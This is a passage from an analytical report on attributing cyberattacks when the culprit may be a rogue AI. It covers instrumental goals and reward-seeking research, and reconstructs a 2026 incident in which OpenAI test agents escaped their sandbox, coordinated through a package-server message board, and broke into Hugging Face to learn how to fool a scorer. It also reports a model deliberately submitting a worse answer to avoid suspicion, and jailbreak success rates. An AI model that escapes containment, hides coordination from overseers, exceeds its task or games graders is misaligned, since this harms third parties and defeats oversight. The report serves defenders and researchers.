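People also tend to give the catch-all too little weight. Heuer describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the ignition and fuel systems, and a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group of mechanics saw the diagram without three of the named branches. They should have added all the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems", but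 they added only half of them. People who were not mechanics did much worse. Cyber analysts face a less familiar problem and have to list the possible explanations themselves.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly been in the same position. According to his argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the evidence for Aristotle's account of motion, and later for those of Descartes and Newton, also supported the theories that eventually replaced them, but scientists of the time had never thought of those theories. Stanford concludes that our own best theories probably also have rivals that fit the evidence equally well but that nobody has thought of yet. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

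Philip Kitcher argued in 1993, before Stanford's work, against the general claim that every theory has rivals that make exactly the same predictions. He demanded "a rival explanation" before he would give up any confidence in a theory. He did not count merely possible rivals, since someone can always suggest that a demon or a perfect forger arranged the evidence. The railway analysts can meet Kitcher's demand, because a rogue AI is a specific suspect and, if it were guilty, continued theft of computing power would be probable. An analyst who leaves it off the list has thought of it, or could easily have done so, and has not written it down. This mistake is easier to correct than the failure to conceive of a rival that Stanford describes.

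The other argument is a direct reply to Stanford and concerns who searches for alternatives. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses the objection that individual scientists can miss an alternative without science as a whole missing it, and he finds two answers to it inadequate. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the risk of an unnoticed rival depends on how a scientific community is organised and how long a theory has been around. This should reassure physicists more than cyber investigators. A theory of motion faces critics for decades, whereas a government may accuse a state within days of an attack, as Estonia did, on evidence that few outsiders can examine. After the Sony attack, outsiders did propose rival culprits, including insiders and independent North Koreans, but all of them were human.

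### A culprit whose goals are unknown

Adding the AI to the list does not tell the analysts how to judge its motives. To use motive as evidence, they need to know how probable the attack would be if the AI had chosen the target, and that depends on what the AI wants. The example's figure of 0.2 assumed that the AI had no interest in state A and helped it by accident. But someone may have trained the AI on A's propaganda, or the AI may have had some reason to stop those particular trains. If the analysts replaced 0.2 with 0.02, the probability that the AI was the attacker would be 7%. With 0.6 it would be 70%, and they have no evidence to choose between the two.

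Norland's team could rule out the foreign builder because it knew what builders want. The same reasoning fails for a suspect whose goals are unknown, because anything the suspect took or left might have served those goals.

Analysts may also doubt that a suspect is guilty because they cannot work out its motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* reports a standard that the philosopher Hepfer proposes for theories about secret plots. A good theory should be clear about the plotters' goals, and the plot should serve those goals if it succeeds. By this standard, a theory with obscure motives is suspicious. This is sound advice about human plotters, since an accuser who cannot say what they wanted has probably not found them. But it would count against an accurate theory about a rogue AI, because an unfamiliar machine may have motives that analysts cannot guess.

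Analysts who do not know how the other side thinks tend to assume that it will act as their own side would in the same circumstances, which Heuer calls mirror-imaging. In 1977 US intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they could see no enemy South Africa could use such a weapon against. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after US analysts had assumed that fear of American sanctions would deter its new government. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed that failure, called this way of thinking the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

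Both errors were about governments, which analysts can at least study through newspapers, histories and retired ministers. Heuer advises working out how the other country sees its own interests. When that is impossible, he accepts that mirror-imaging may be the only option, but he would put little confidence in the result.

An analyst can mirror-image an AI even after putting it on the list. Suppose the railway analysts imagine a rogue AI as a kind of criminal that would want money and would say so. They would give it the criminals' likelihoods, 0.1 and 0.01. With the same prior of 0.05, its probability would end below 1%, and A's would return to 89%. The analysts could truthfully say they had considered an AI, but their answer would be almost the same as if they had not.

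Victims also tend to assume that an attack was about them. Heuer writes that people overestimate their own importance as a target of other people's behaviour and expect large effects to have large causes. A government whose railway is disabled during a border dispute will find it hard to believe that the intruder had no interest in the railway. The people who connected the attack on Dyn with the election made the same mistake.

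### Somebody always benefits

Even very bad events usually benefit someone. *Monocasual Explanation, and Cui Bono Inferences*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Military contractors earned a great deal from the rise in US military spending that followed, but this does not show that they planned the attacks. The chapter adds that people infer guilt from gain more easily when they want a single chain of causes and a single party behind everything.

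Asking who benefited from a disaster will often produce an innocent suspect. Suppose ten governments, gangs and companies have some interest in a country, and each has an independent 20% chance of gaining from any given disaster there. The chance that none of them gains is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so an investigator will find at least one beneficiary about 89% of the time, even if the disaster was an accident. With twenty interested parties, the figure is about 99%.

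The question can also produce too many names. *Conspiracy Theories* reports Hepfer's discussion of President Kennedy's assassination in 1963, in which five groups have plausible motives for backing the gunman, Lee Harvey Oswald: the military-industrial complex, the American mafia, the Russian secret service, Fidel Castro and the US Secret Service. Which one seems most plausible depends on what a person already believes about the world. The official account is that Oswald acted alone, so the right answer may be none of the five.

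A suspect's gain from an attack is still evidence against it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the suspect would have gained anyway. In the railway example, A's gain was three times as probable if A was guilty as if the rogue AI was (0.6 against 0.2), which is a modest reason to suspect A. If A were a large neighbour that gained from half of everything that went wrong across the border, the ratio would be 0.6 to 0.5, and its gain would be almost no evidence of guilt.

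Analysts can also count the same benefit twice. They may give state A the highest prior, 0.5, because it stood to gain from trouble on the railway, and then treat its gain from the attack as new evidence. With the original three suspects, applying the benefit likelihoods twice raises state A's probability to 94% after the first piece of evidence, instead of 81%.

Iasiello, writing in *Small Wars Journal* with nearly twenty years' experience as a cyber intelligence analyst, thinks analysts can ask who benefits if they also consider new options and examine each one with equal rigour. Otherwise, he warns, the main beneficiary will be the perpetrator nobody expected.

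### If motive is only corroboration

Many analysts would object that they do not work like this. Steffens told O'Donnell-Welch that good attribution should cover all aspects of an attack, and motive is only one. If analysts give motive little weight, the railway example may exaggerate the damage.

In the example, motive counts for little if the likelihoods for the first piece of evidence are close together. The next table compares the original figures with two other versions. In the weak version, the probability that the attack would help A is 0.3 if A did it and 0.2 if anyone else did. In the other, all the likelihoods are equal, so A's gain counts for nothing.

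| Weight of "the attack helps A" | State A, with no AI on the list | State A, with the AI listed | Rogue AI, when listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| Weak | 75% | 32% | 57% |
| None | 67% | 24% | 64% |

The objection is partly right. If the AI is on the suspect list, analysts who give less weight to motive are less likely to be misled, and in the weak version the AI becomes the leading suspect. If the AI is not on the list, giving less weight to motive lowers state A's probability, but A remains the leading suspect. Even analysts who ignore who benefited from the attack assign A a probability of two-thirds.

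Motive affected the calculation before the analysts reached the evidence. The prior of 0.5 for A reflected the border dispute, and the suspect list contained the kinds of people who usually have a reason to stop trains. An analyst can sincerely say that motive played only a small part in the final judgement, even after using it to choose the suspects.

The objection is strongest when investigators have good technical evidence. Suppose they find a trace that is 50 times as probable if A did it as if any other suspect did, such as a direct connection from a network that only A's officials use. In the original version with the AI listed, this takes A from 50% to 98%. Analysts who had forgotten about the AI would have named the same culprit and been right to do so. If the trace is only five times as probable under A, because others could have planted it, A reaches 83%. The connections that North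 Korean hackers made by mistake in the Sony case were closer to the stronger trace, and Norland's investigators had nothing as strong.

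## What would an AI attacker want, and could an analyst recognise it?

The railway analysts guessed that a rogue AI would keep stealing computing power whatever its final aim. If they were right, an attacker with no country and no politics can still have a motive that people can guess. ("Want" and "motive" are shorthand here for the results that a system's choices tend to favour, whether or not it feels anything.)

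In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes human minds as a small cluster in the space of possible minds. He argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a highly capable machine might care only about counting grains of sand. To illustrate how hard it is for people to imagine such a mind, he borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazines had covers showing giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, and the artists presumably never asked whether an insect would find a woman attractive.

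Bostrom thinks that people can predict a good deal about an artificial mind. They may know what its designers built it to do, or that it was copied from a human brain and so may have human motives. An investigator who doesn't know where the attacker came from can only ask what an attacker would find useful for almost any goal.

### Goals that most agents might share

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals would behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully, because they would have drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom's similar list of instrumental goals includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine that calculates digits of pi will find more digits with more computers, and no more if somebody switches it off. Even a machine that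 only has to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking that it has made 32.

Researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for an AI system that could run hacking campaigns for weeks or months without human help. Such an agent would have five practical needs much like Omohundro's drives.

| What the agent must do | What investigators might find | Who else does it |
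|---|---|---|
| Set up and maintain the machines it runs on | Rented or hijacked servers with powerful chips | Spies, criminals |
| Coordinate its copies | Messages between compromised machines | Anyone who runs a botnet |
| Acquire computing power and money | Stolen cloud accounts or cryptocurrency | Criminals, some states |
| Avoid detection and shutdown | Relays, deleted logs, spare copies | Almost every intruder |
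| Adapt and improve | Tools that change after defenders block them | Any well-funded hacker group |

Some philosophers doubt that AI systems would seek survival or resources by default. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that resources would often be useful to an agent but denies that it follows that the agent will try to get them. For example, a billion dollars would be useful to Gallow, but not useful enough to justify the time needed to earn it. Gallow uses decision theory to work out which choices a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires would be more likely to make. The agent tends to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open for later, but Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay it.

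Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI may also have several goals. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

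An agent that can explain why an action is wrong may still do it. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action will cause from letting that knowledge affect the choice. An agent that has worked for a long time to get past an obstacle may give little weight to the consequences of its actions, and the post finds some evidence of this in recent incidents.

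Gallow and Thorstad mainly argue against the claim that advanced AI will probably bring catastrophe. Investigators need a much weaker claim, because they start from an attack that has already happened. Most people would never rob a bank, but a detective investigating a bank robbery can reasonably assume that the robber wanted money and lacked the kind of scruples Thorstad describes. In the same way, if a rogue AI did break into the railway's servers, its other values did not stop it.

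Investigators still have to predict what that AI would do next, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows why this is hard. He partly defends the idea that agents seek power, which he defines as the range of results an agent can bring about or make more or less likely. On several versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to choose a more powerful position as a less powerful one. But often neither of two positions is clearly more powerful.

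Suppose four outcomes are possible, and an agent must choose between two positions. Position X lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Position Y lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of a sixth. An agent that fears one outcome and is content with the rest will choose X, because Y leaves a one-in-six risk of the outcome it fears. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest will choose Y, because Y gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. Analysts cannot predict the choice unless they know something about the agent's goals.

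Tarsney expects the theory to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting agents that have many rivals and for which seeking power is risky, such as an intruder hiding on other people's servers.

The practical needs in the table are therefore a better guide than the general theory. Whatever its goals, a rogue AI that is still attacking networks after three months must have had computers to run on throughout. But it may have used one forgotten cloud account the whole time and never had to steal another.

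### Would the theft of computing power point to an AI?

Humans also carry out every activity in the table. Criminals steal money and computing power, and prosecutors say North Korean hackers robbed a central bank. An investigator who asks who benefits from hijacked servers will first suspect thieves, and will usually be right.

The earlier calculation may have made the AI look more distinctive than it is. The analysts gave the silence and continued theft a likelihood of 0.01 if criminals were responsible. If they learned that gangs had begun reselling stolen server time to people who want to run AI models, they might raise that figure to 0.1. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability that criminals were responsible would rise from 2.5% to 20%, while the AI's would fall from 44% to 36% and state A's from 50% to 41%.

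### An ordinary task, or a high score

An AI may attack a network to do a job that somebody gave it. Suppose a grain trader asks an AI agent to forecast which ships will be able to use Norland's port next year. The forecast depends on the depth of the water, so the agent breaks into the port authority and copies the depth charts. It ignores the price sheets, which would not help. It then breaks into the dredging firm and the fisheries ministry, which have surveys of the same seabed. The trader did not ask for the break-ins and would be horrified by them, so the agent is a rogue AI by this report's definition, although its goal is ordinary.

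Norland's investigators would find the same evidence that led them to Estmark. They ruled out a rival builder because the intruder had left the price sheets, and they had no reason to think of a grain trader. The trader does benefit, so asking who benefits could in principle lead them to it. But a slightly better forecast is a tiny gain compared with a claim to disputed waters, and few analysts would expect anyone to break into a ministry for it.

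AI systems have often found unexpected ways to do what their developers rewarded. Thorstad cites a system that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Testers have seen similar behaviour in cyber tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the company Irregular's tests of a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model carried out multistage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions.

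A model can also adopt the reward itself as its goal. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model that learns to aim for high scores will often look just like one that does what its developers want, because the grader usually rewards the behaviour they want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that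 could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A model's beliefs about its grader can therefore strongly affect its behaviour, and this influence grew during training. The percentages are not estimates of how often a released model would break such a promise, because the researchers had planted the beliefs and the models were unfinished.

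Such a model could commit a crime that benefits nobody. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If a model broke into another company's server to get the answers, investigators would probably suspect a competitor or a thief who planned to sell them. They would look for someone who had used or sold the stolen data, but no such person would exist.

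### Targets left over from a former operator

A rogue AI could also have a state's goals because it used to work for that state. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes how this might happen. In its scenario, a government orders an AI to disrupt another country's elections. The AI breaks into the electoral commission and learns from stolen documents that staff print the voter lists a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and backups the day before printing.

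The same system could escape its makers during testing or use. If it copies itself to many networks and splits its model among many machines, defenders have to find every piece to be sure they have removed it. Dubber and Lazar expect states to build these agents mainly to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, because such threats give leverage over other governments. They also expect states to rush the agents into service before fully testing them.

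Dubber and Lazar point out that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion in damage with no ability to adapt, so agents that break down without supervision might still do serious harm. They add that hackers have stolen hundreds of gigabytes at a time without victims noticing promptly, so files large enough to hold an AI model might not be noticed quickly either. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

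Suppose Estmark's navy built an agent to copy harbour plans and then lost control of it. An investigator who asked who benefits would name Estmark, which built the agent and chose its targets but no longer directs it. Norland, the victim, could protest or impose sanctions, but Estmark might be unable to stop the attacks even if it wanted to. Estmark could truthfully say that it had not ordered the latest break-in, but Norland would be unlikely to believe it.

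Estmark might later give up its claim to the waters while the agent kept stealing depth charts. The attack would then fit the interests Estmark had a year earlier. Analysts who followed the politics closely would notice the mismatch, as Kaspersky's researchers did when North Korea seemed an unlikely attacker of the Olympics. The mismatch correctly suggested a false flag in the Olympics case, but here it would wrongly suggest that somebody was framing Estmark.

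The former operator need not be a state. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. If a criminal gang lost control of an agent built on such a model, the agent might keep looking for victims who could pay, even with nobody left to collect the money.

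### Goals that change

An AI system may have no lasting goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in certain situations. A model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation but think about graders when a task resembles its training. If no grader is present, the model has no approval to seek, and its developers' intentions may no longer guide its behaviour.

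A model can also be wrong about what earns a reward. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, even dangerous ones. Late in training, some models' reasoning about their situation became so complicated that the researchers found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training. The researchers had this difficulty even though they could read the models' written reasoning, while investigators at a port would probably have only logs of what the model did.

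Other evidence suggests that goals may become more stable. Bostrom and Gallow both expect capable agents to tend to preserve their goals. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that the model sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might shape later versions of itself. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and warn that the same reasoning could let a model preserve goals its developers did not want.

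Researchers may eventually learn more about which goals a given kind of training produces. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such findings would help investigators only if they already knew which model carried out the attack and how its developers trained it.

The full list of victims was the best evidence of motive in the Sony and Olympic cases, but it would be of little use against an agent whose goals change. Such an agent might break into a bank, a ministry and a games company within a week, for three unrelated reasons. Analysts group attacks partly by strategic similarity, so they might well divide this campaign into three. If they then asked who benefits from each, they would suspect a criminal gang, a foreign government and a bored teenager. Each answer would be reasonable on its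 own, and nobody would have cause to compare the three.

### What would it need next?

Investigators can ask what any attacker would need next. This question does not require a beneficiary, and the answer is a prediction they can check. In the railway case, a state that wanted to stop the trains would next attack something else that Norland's neighbours would call military, such as fuel depots or signalling. An AI that wanted computing power would look for powerful chips in any country. Dubber and Lazar suggest that such an agent would install full copies of itself only where there was enough capacity, such as on idle clusters of AI chips or neglected cryptocurrency farms.

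Suppose the next victim is an animation studio on another continent that has many powerful chips and no connection to the border dispute. The analysts judge this twelve times as probable if the culprit is an AI or a criminal gang (0.6) as if it is state A or a terrorist group (0.05). They start from the probabilities that allow for gangs reselling server time.

| Suspect | Before the studio | After the studio |
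|---|---|---|
| State A | 41% | 6% |
| Criminals | 20% | 34% |
| Terrorists | 3% | 0.4% |
| Rogue AI | 36% | 60% |

The attack on the studio nearly rules out state A, which had been the leading suspect. It doesn't help distinguish the AI from the criminals, because both would want the studio's chips. The AI remains 1.75 times as probable as the criminals.

Investigators should also be cautious about predicting exactly how an AI will act. Bostrom warns that an agent may pursue a predictable instrumental goal in ways that people would never think of. Analysts might correctly expect the AI to seek computing power but protect the wrong facilities.

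The other kinds of AI attacker would be harder to predict from their needs. The grain trader's agent needs seabed surveys, and once it has made its forecast it needs nothing more. Analysts could predict its next step only if they knew its task. Estmark's lost agent needs servers to run on, but its old orders are a better guide to its next victim. Asking who benefits is still useful in that case, provided analysts ask who would have benefited when Estmark wrote the orders. If an agent's goals keep changing, analysts may be able to predict only that it will need somewhere to run.

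Even a correct prediction is only about the operator, not any sponsor behind it. A government or gang that directs an AI attack also needs chips to run the AI, and it may prefer stealing them to paying a cloud company that keeps customer records. The theft at the animation studio could therefore have been carried out by a rogue AI, or by an AI whose sponsor wanted to avoid leaving such records.

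## Whom did defenders suspect when AI systems attacked in 2026?

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and for about a week the company did not know whose agents they were. They belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could hack. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not know they had done so. The attacker was therefore a rogue AI, and the public record shows what kind of attacker people suspected before they knew.

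The agents escaped from their test environment through flaws in a server that supplied them with software, then used leaked credentials and malicious datasets to take control of machines inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Its summary appears in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The dates below come from that reconstruction and the technical report OpenAI published in August.

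| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | First action that Hugging Face could recover from the agents' logs |
| 11 | The agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 | Last recovered action; Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
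| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

### What Hugging Face knew and what it assumed

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face correctly blamed an autonomous AI agent system that had driven the intrusion "end to end". It based this on technical evidence that the intruder had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, using software that looked like a security researcher's tool for letting a model work on its own. Hugging Face could not tell which model the agents used. It had told law enforcement but named no suspect.

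Hugging Face came close to listing suspects when it wrote that it did not know whether the agents ran on "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A jailbroken model is one that a user has tricked into ignoring its rules, and anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Both possibilities suggest somebody who wanted an unrestricted model in order to misuse it. OpenAI had instead reduced its own models' safeguards so that a test would show everything they could do. Hugging Face was listing kinds of models rather than culprits, but it did not mention a developer's own experiment.

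The rest of the wording is weaker evidence. Security staff routinely write "attacker", "actor" and "adversary" for whoever broke in, so those words need not imply a person. The company also wrote that such tools lower the cost of running a long campaign, which makes most sense if somebody is paying for one. Its analysts had tried to separate real damage from "decoy activity", as if the intruder had meant to mislead them. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), most of the agents' actions failed, so some of the apparent decoys may have been failures.

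*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 20 July as believing that it had caught the attack before "the initiating humans were put in the loop". The same article reports Hugging Face's view that no human had initiated the attack or directed its progress. The two statements are compatible if Delangue thought that somebody had launched the agents, left them to work and meant to come back. He would have been partly right, because OpenAI's employees had started the test, but they were not waiting for stolen data.

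Delangue's guess was reasonable. Earlier that month the security company Sysdig had described Jadepuffer, which it called the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent. Somebody presumably wanted the ransom, so the most recent known autonomous attack appeared to have a human sponsor.

### Five days of coverage

Press coverage between 16 and 21 July contained little speculation about states or criminals. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that the company had not publicly attributed the attack. The article mentioned state hackers and cybercriminals only as groups developing their own AI tools. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) and *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* (Paganini, 2026), both published the same day, referred to "attackers" without naming any.

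This only partly supports the worry that defenders will look for the wrong kind of suspect. People assumed that a human was behind the agents, but they did not accuse a familiar enemy. Hugging Face had little reason to guess. It had already closed the hole and called the police, so in the terms of Edwards and colleagues' accusation game, it lost little by staying silent. No border dispute or coming election pointed to an obvious suspect either. Five days is also a short time in which to make an accusation, although Estonia's foreign minister made one in four.

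Commentators connected the incident with the politics of AI regulation. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, used the episode to argue against restricting American models, an argument that did not depend on who the attacker was.

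On 17 July Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a thread about another Chinese model, Kimi K3, that open-weight models are effectively "ungovernable". ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* contrasts the thread with OpenAI's admission four days later and asks whose model had turned out to be ungovernable. Ball was not writing about the break-in, so the thread is not evidence of whom anyone suspected, but it does show which models were worrying people that week. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) similarly notes that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese model had helped with the defence.

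Schneier concludes that the same events would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. If he is right, the reaction would have rested partly on weak evidence, because anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model. Hugging Face, the victim, was running GLM-5.2 that week, so an investigator could not have inferred a Chinese sponsor from logs showing that the agents used it too.

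### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI owned the attacking agents, but it did not suspect itself at first either. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it thought it might be a victim and wanted to know, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data.

By then OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of trouble, and the company's technical report describes both what they noticed and how they understood it. On 8 May, during training, an agent was given a task that required files it could not reach without internet access. It tried and failed to get out through the server that supplied software packages, but found that it could leave files there. Four days later another agent left a note on the server that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and began to answer, so the server became an unplanned message board. On 26 May agents got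 onto the internet and created a repository on Hugging Face with somebody else's leaked credentials. OpenAI has found no evidence that this incident was connected with the July break-in.

An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm when something scanned the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call attributed the activity correctly but did not think it dangerous, and they advised that there was no need to stop the test.

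Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package server and crashed it. Responders found an unauthorised account and signs that the intruder had gained full administrative control. They treated this as the compromise of one server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and told its manufacturer about the flaw. They resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders of the incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been cooperating.

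The responders had asked how the agents got in and closed that route, but they apparently gave less thought to what the agents were trying to reach. Considering motive would have helped. On 13 May an agent looking for a missing file had reasoned that its task might have come from Hugging Face, and had searched there with a leaked token. Anyone who knew that would have had reason to expect the agents to go back to Hugging Face by another route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as a story of warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

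The agents were eventually discovered because they attacked OpenAI too. On 19 July the monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Staff traced it to another ExploitGym run but still saw no link with Hugging Face. On 20 July, while cleaning up, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face about replacing them.

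Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its own intruder had stolen them. It added that its investigation had turned up the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI, which had been trying to warn a victim, discovered that it was responsible for the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs these events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

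Earlier press reports gave a slightly different account. Security Affairs' *Reuters*, citing the news agency's sources, reports that OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face's announcement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts OpenAI's confirmation roughly ten days after the attack of 11 July. The accounts agree that identical traces in the two companies' records identified the agents, and nobody identified them by asking who would benefit.

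Hugging Face itself held one of these traces, the name of an OpenAI server, although OpenAI's report does not establish when Hugging Face found it or whether an outsider could have recognised it. If Hugging Face had found it by 16 July and could recognise it, the company already had technical evidence pointing to OpenAI.

### What the agents wanted

In its *Anatomy*, Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was, from the agents' point of view, an attempt to cheat on a test. The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to turn a report of a software flaw into a working attack. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had guessed the company might store the test's solutions and had come to steal them. The only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or with CyberGym, a related set of hacking problems.

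OpenAI's explanation is similar, but it also gives a reason for the agents' persistence. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The internal model that did most of the work had also learned during training to keep going for a very long time, and had sometimes been rewarded for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

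*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a different account of the purpose. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI working with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

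According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents hardly needed the answers. Within hours of setting up the main board, they worked out how the test generated the secret codes that counted as proof of success, so they could produce the code for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so no honest attack could satisfy such a scorer. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

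The agents broke into a company to learn how to fool that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had not built the check into its version of the test, so the agents could have submitted the codes at once.

An investigator looking for someone who stood to gain from the attack would have found nobody. OpenAI gained nothing, no competitor or government received anything useful, and the agents were mistaken about what they would gain. Many agents were not pursuing their own success. Some spoiled their own tasks in risky experiments so that others could learn from the results, and "recruiters" looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to volunteer. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and was unethical, but they joined partly out of a general inclination to help their fellow agents.

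These findings are limited because the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. They write only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer. But they had the attacking agents' written reasoning, which is far better evidence of motive than Hugging Face's investigators had.

The agents' conduct inside Hugging Face would have revealed little about who was behind the attack. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, points out in Forlini's second article that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. He concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things". The NSA hacker who doubted that Iraq was behind Solar Sunrise had judged the intruders by the same kind of evidence. But a patient spy would also avoid breaking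 things, so this caution rules out little besides vandalism.

Some experts object to calling the agents rogue. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam argues that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the AI followed the instructions in its prompt. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the incident with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped. Both have a point about responsibility, but a company can be answerable for an attack it never ordered. For attribution, the attack on Hugging Face had no sponsor, even though OpenAI sponsored the test.

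### Would the files have given the agents away?

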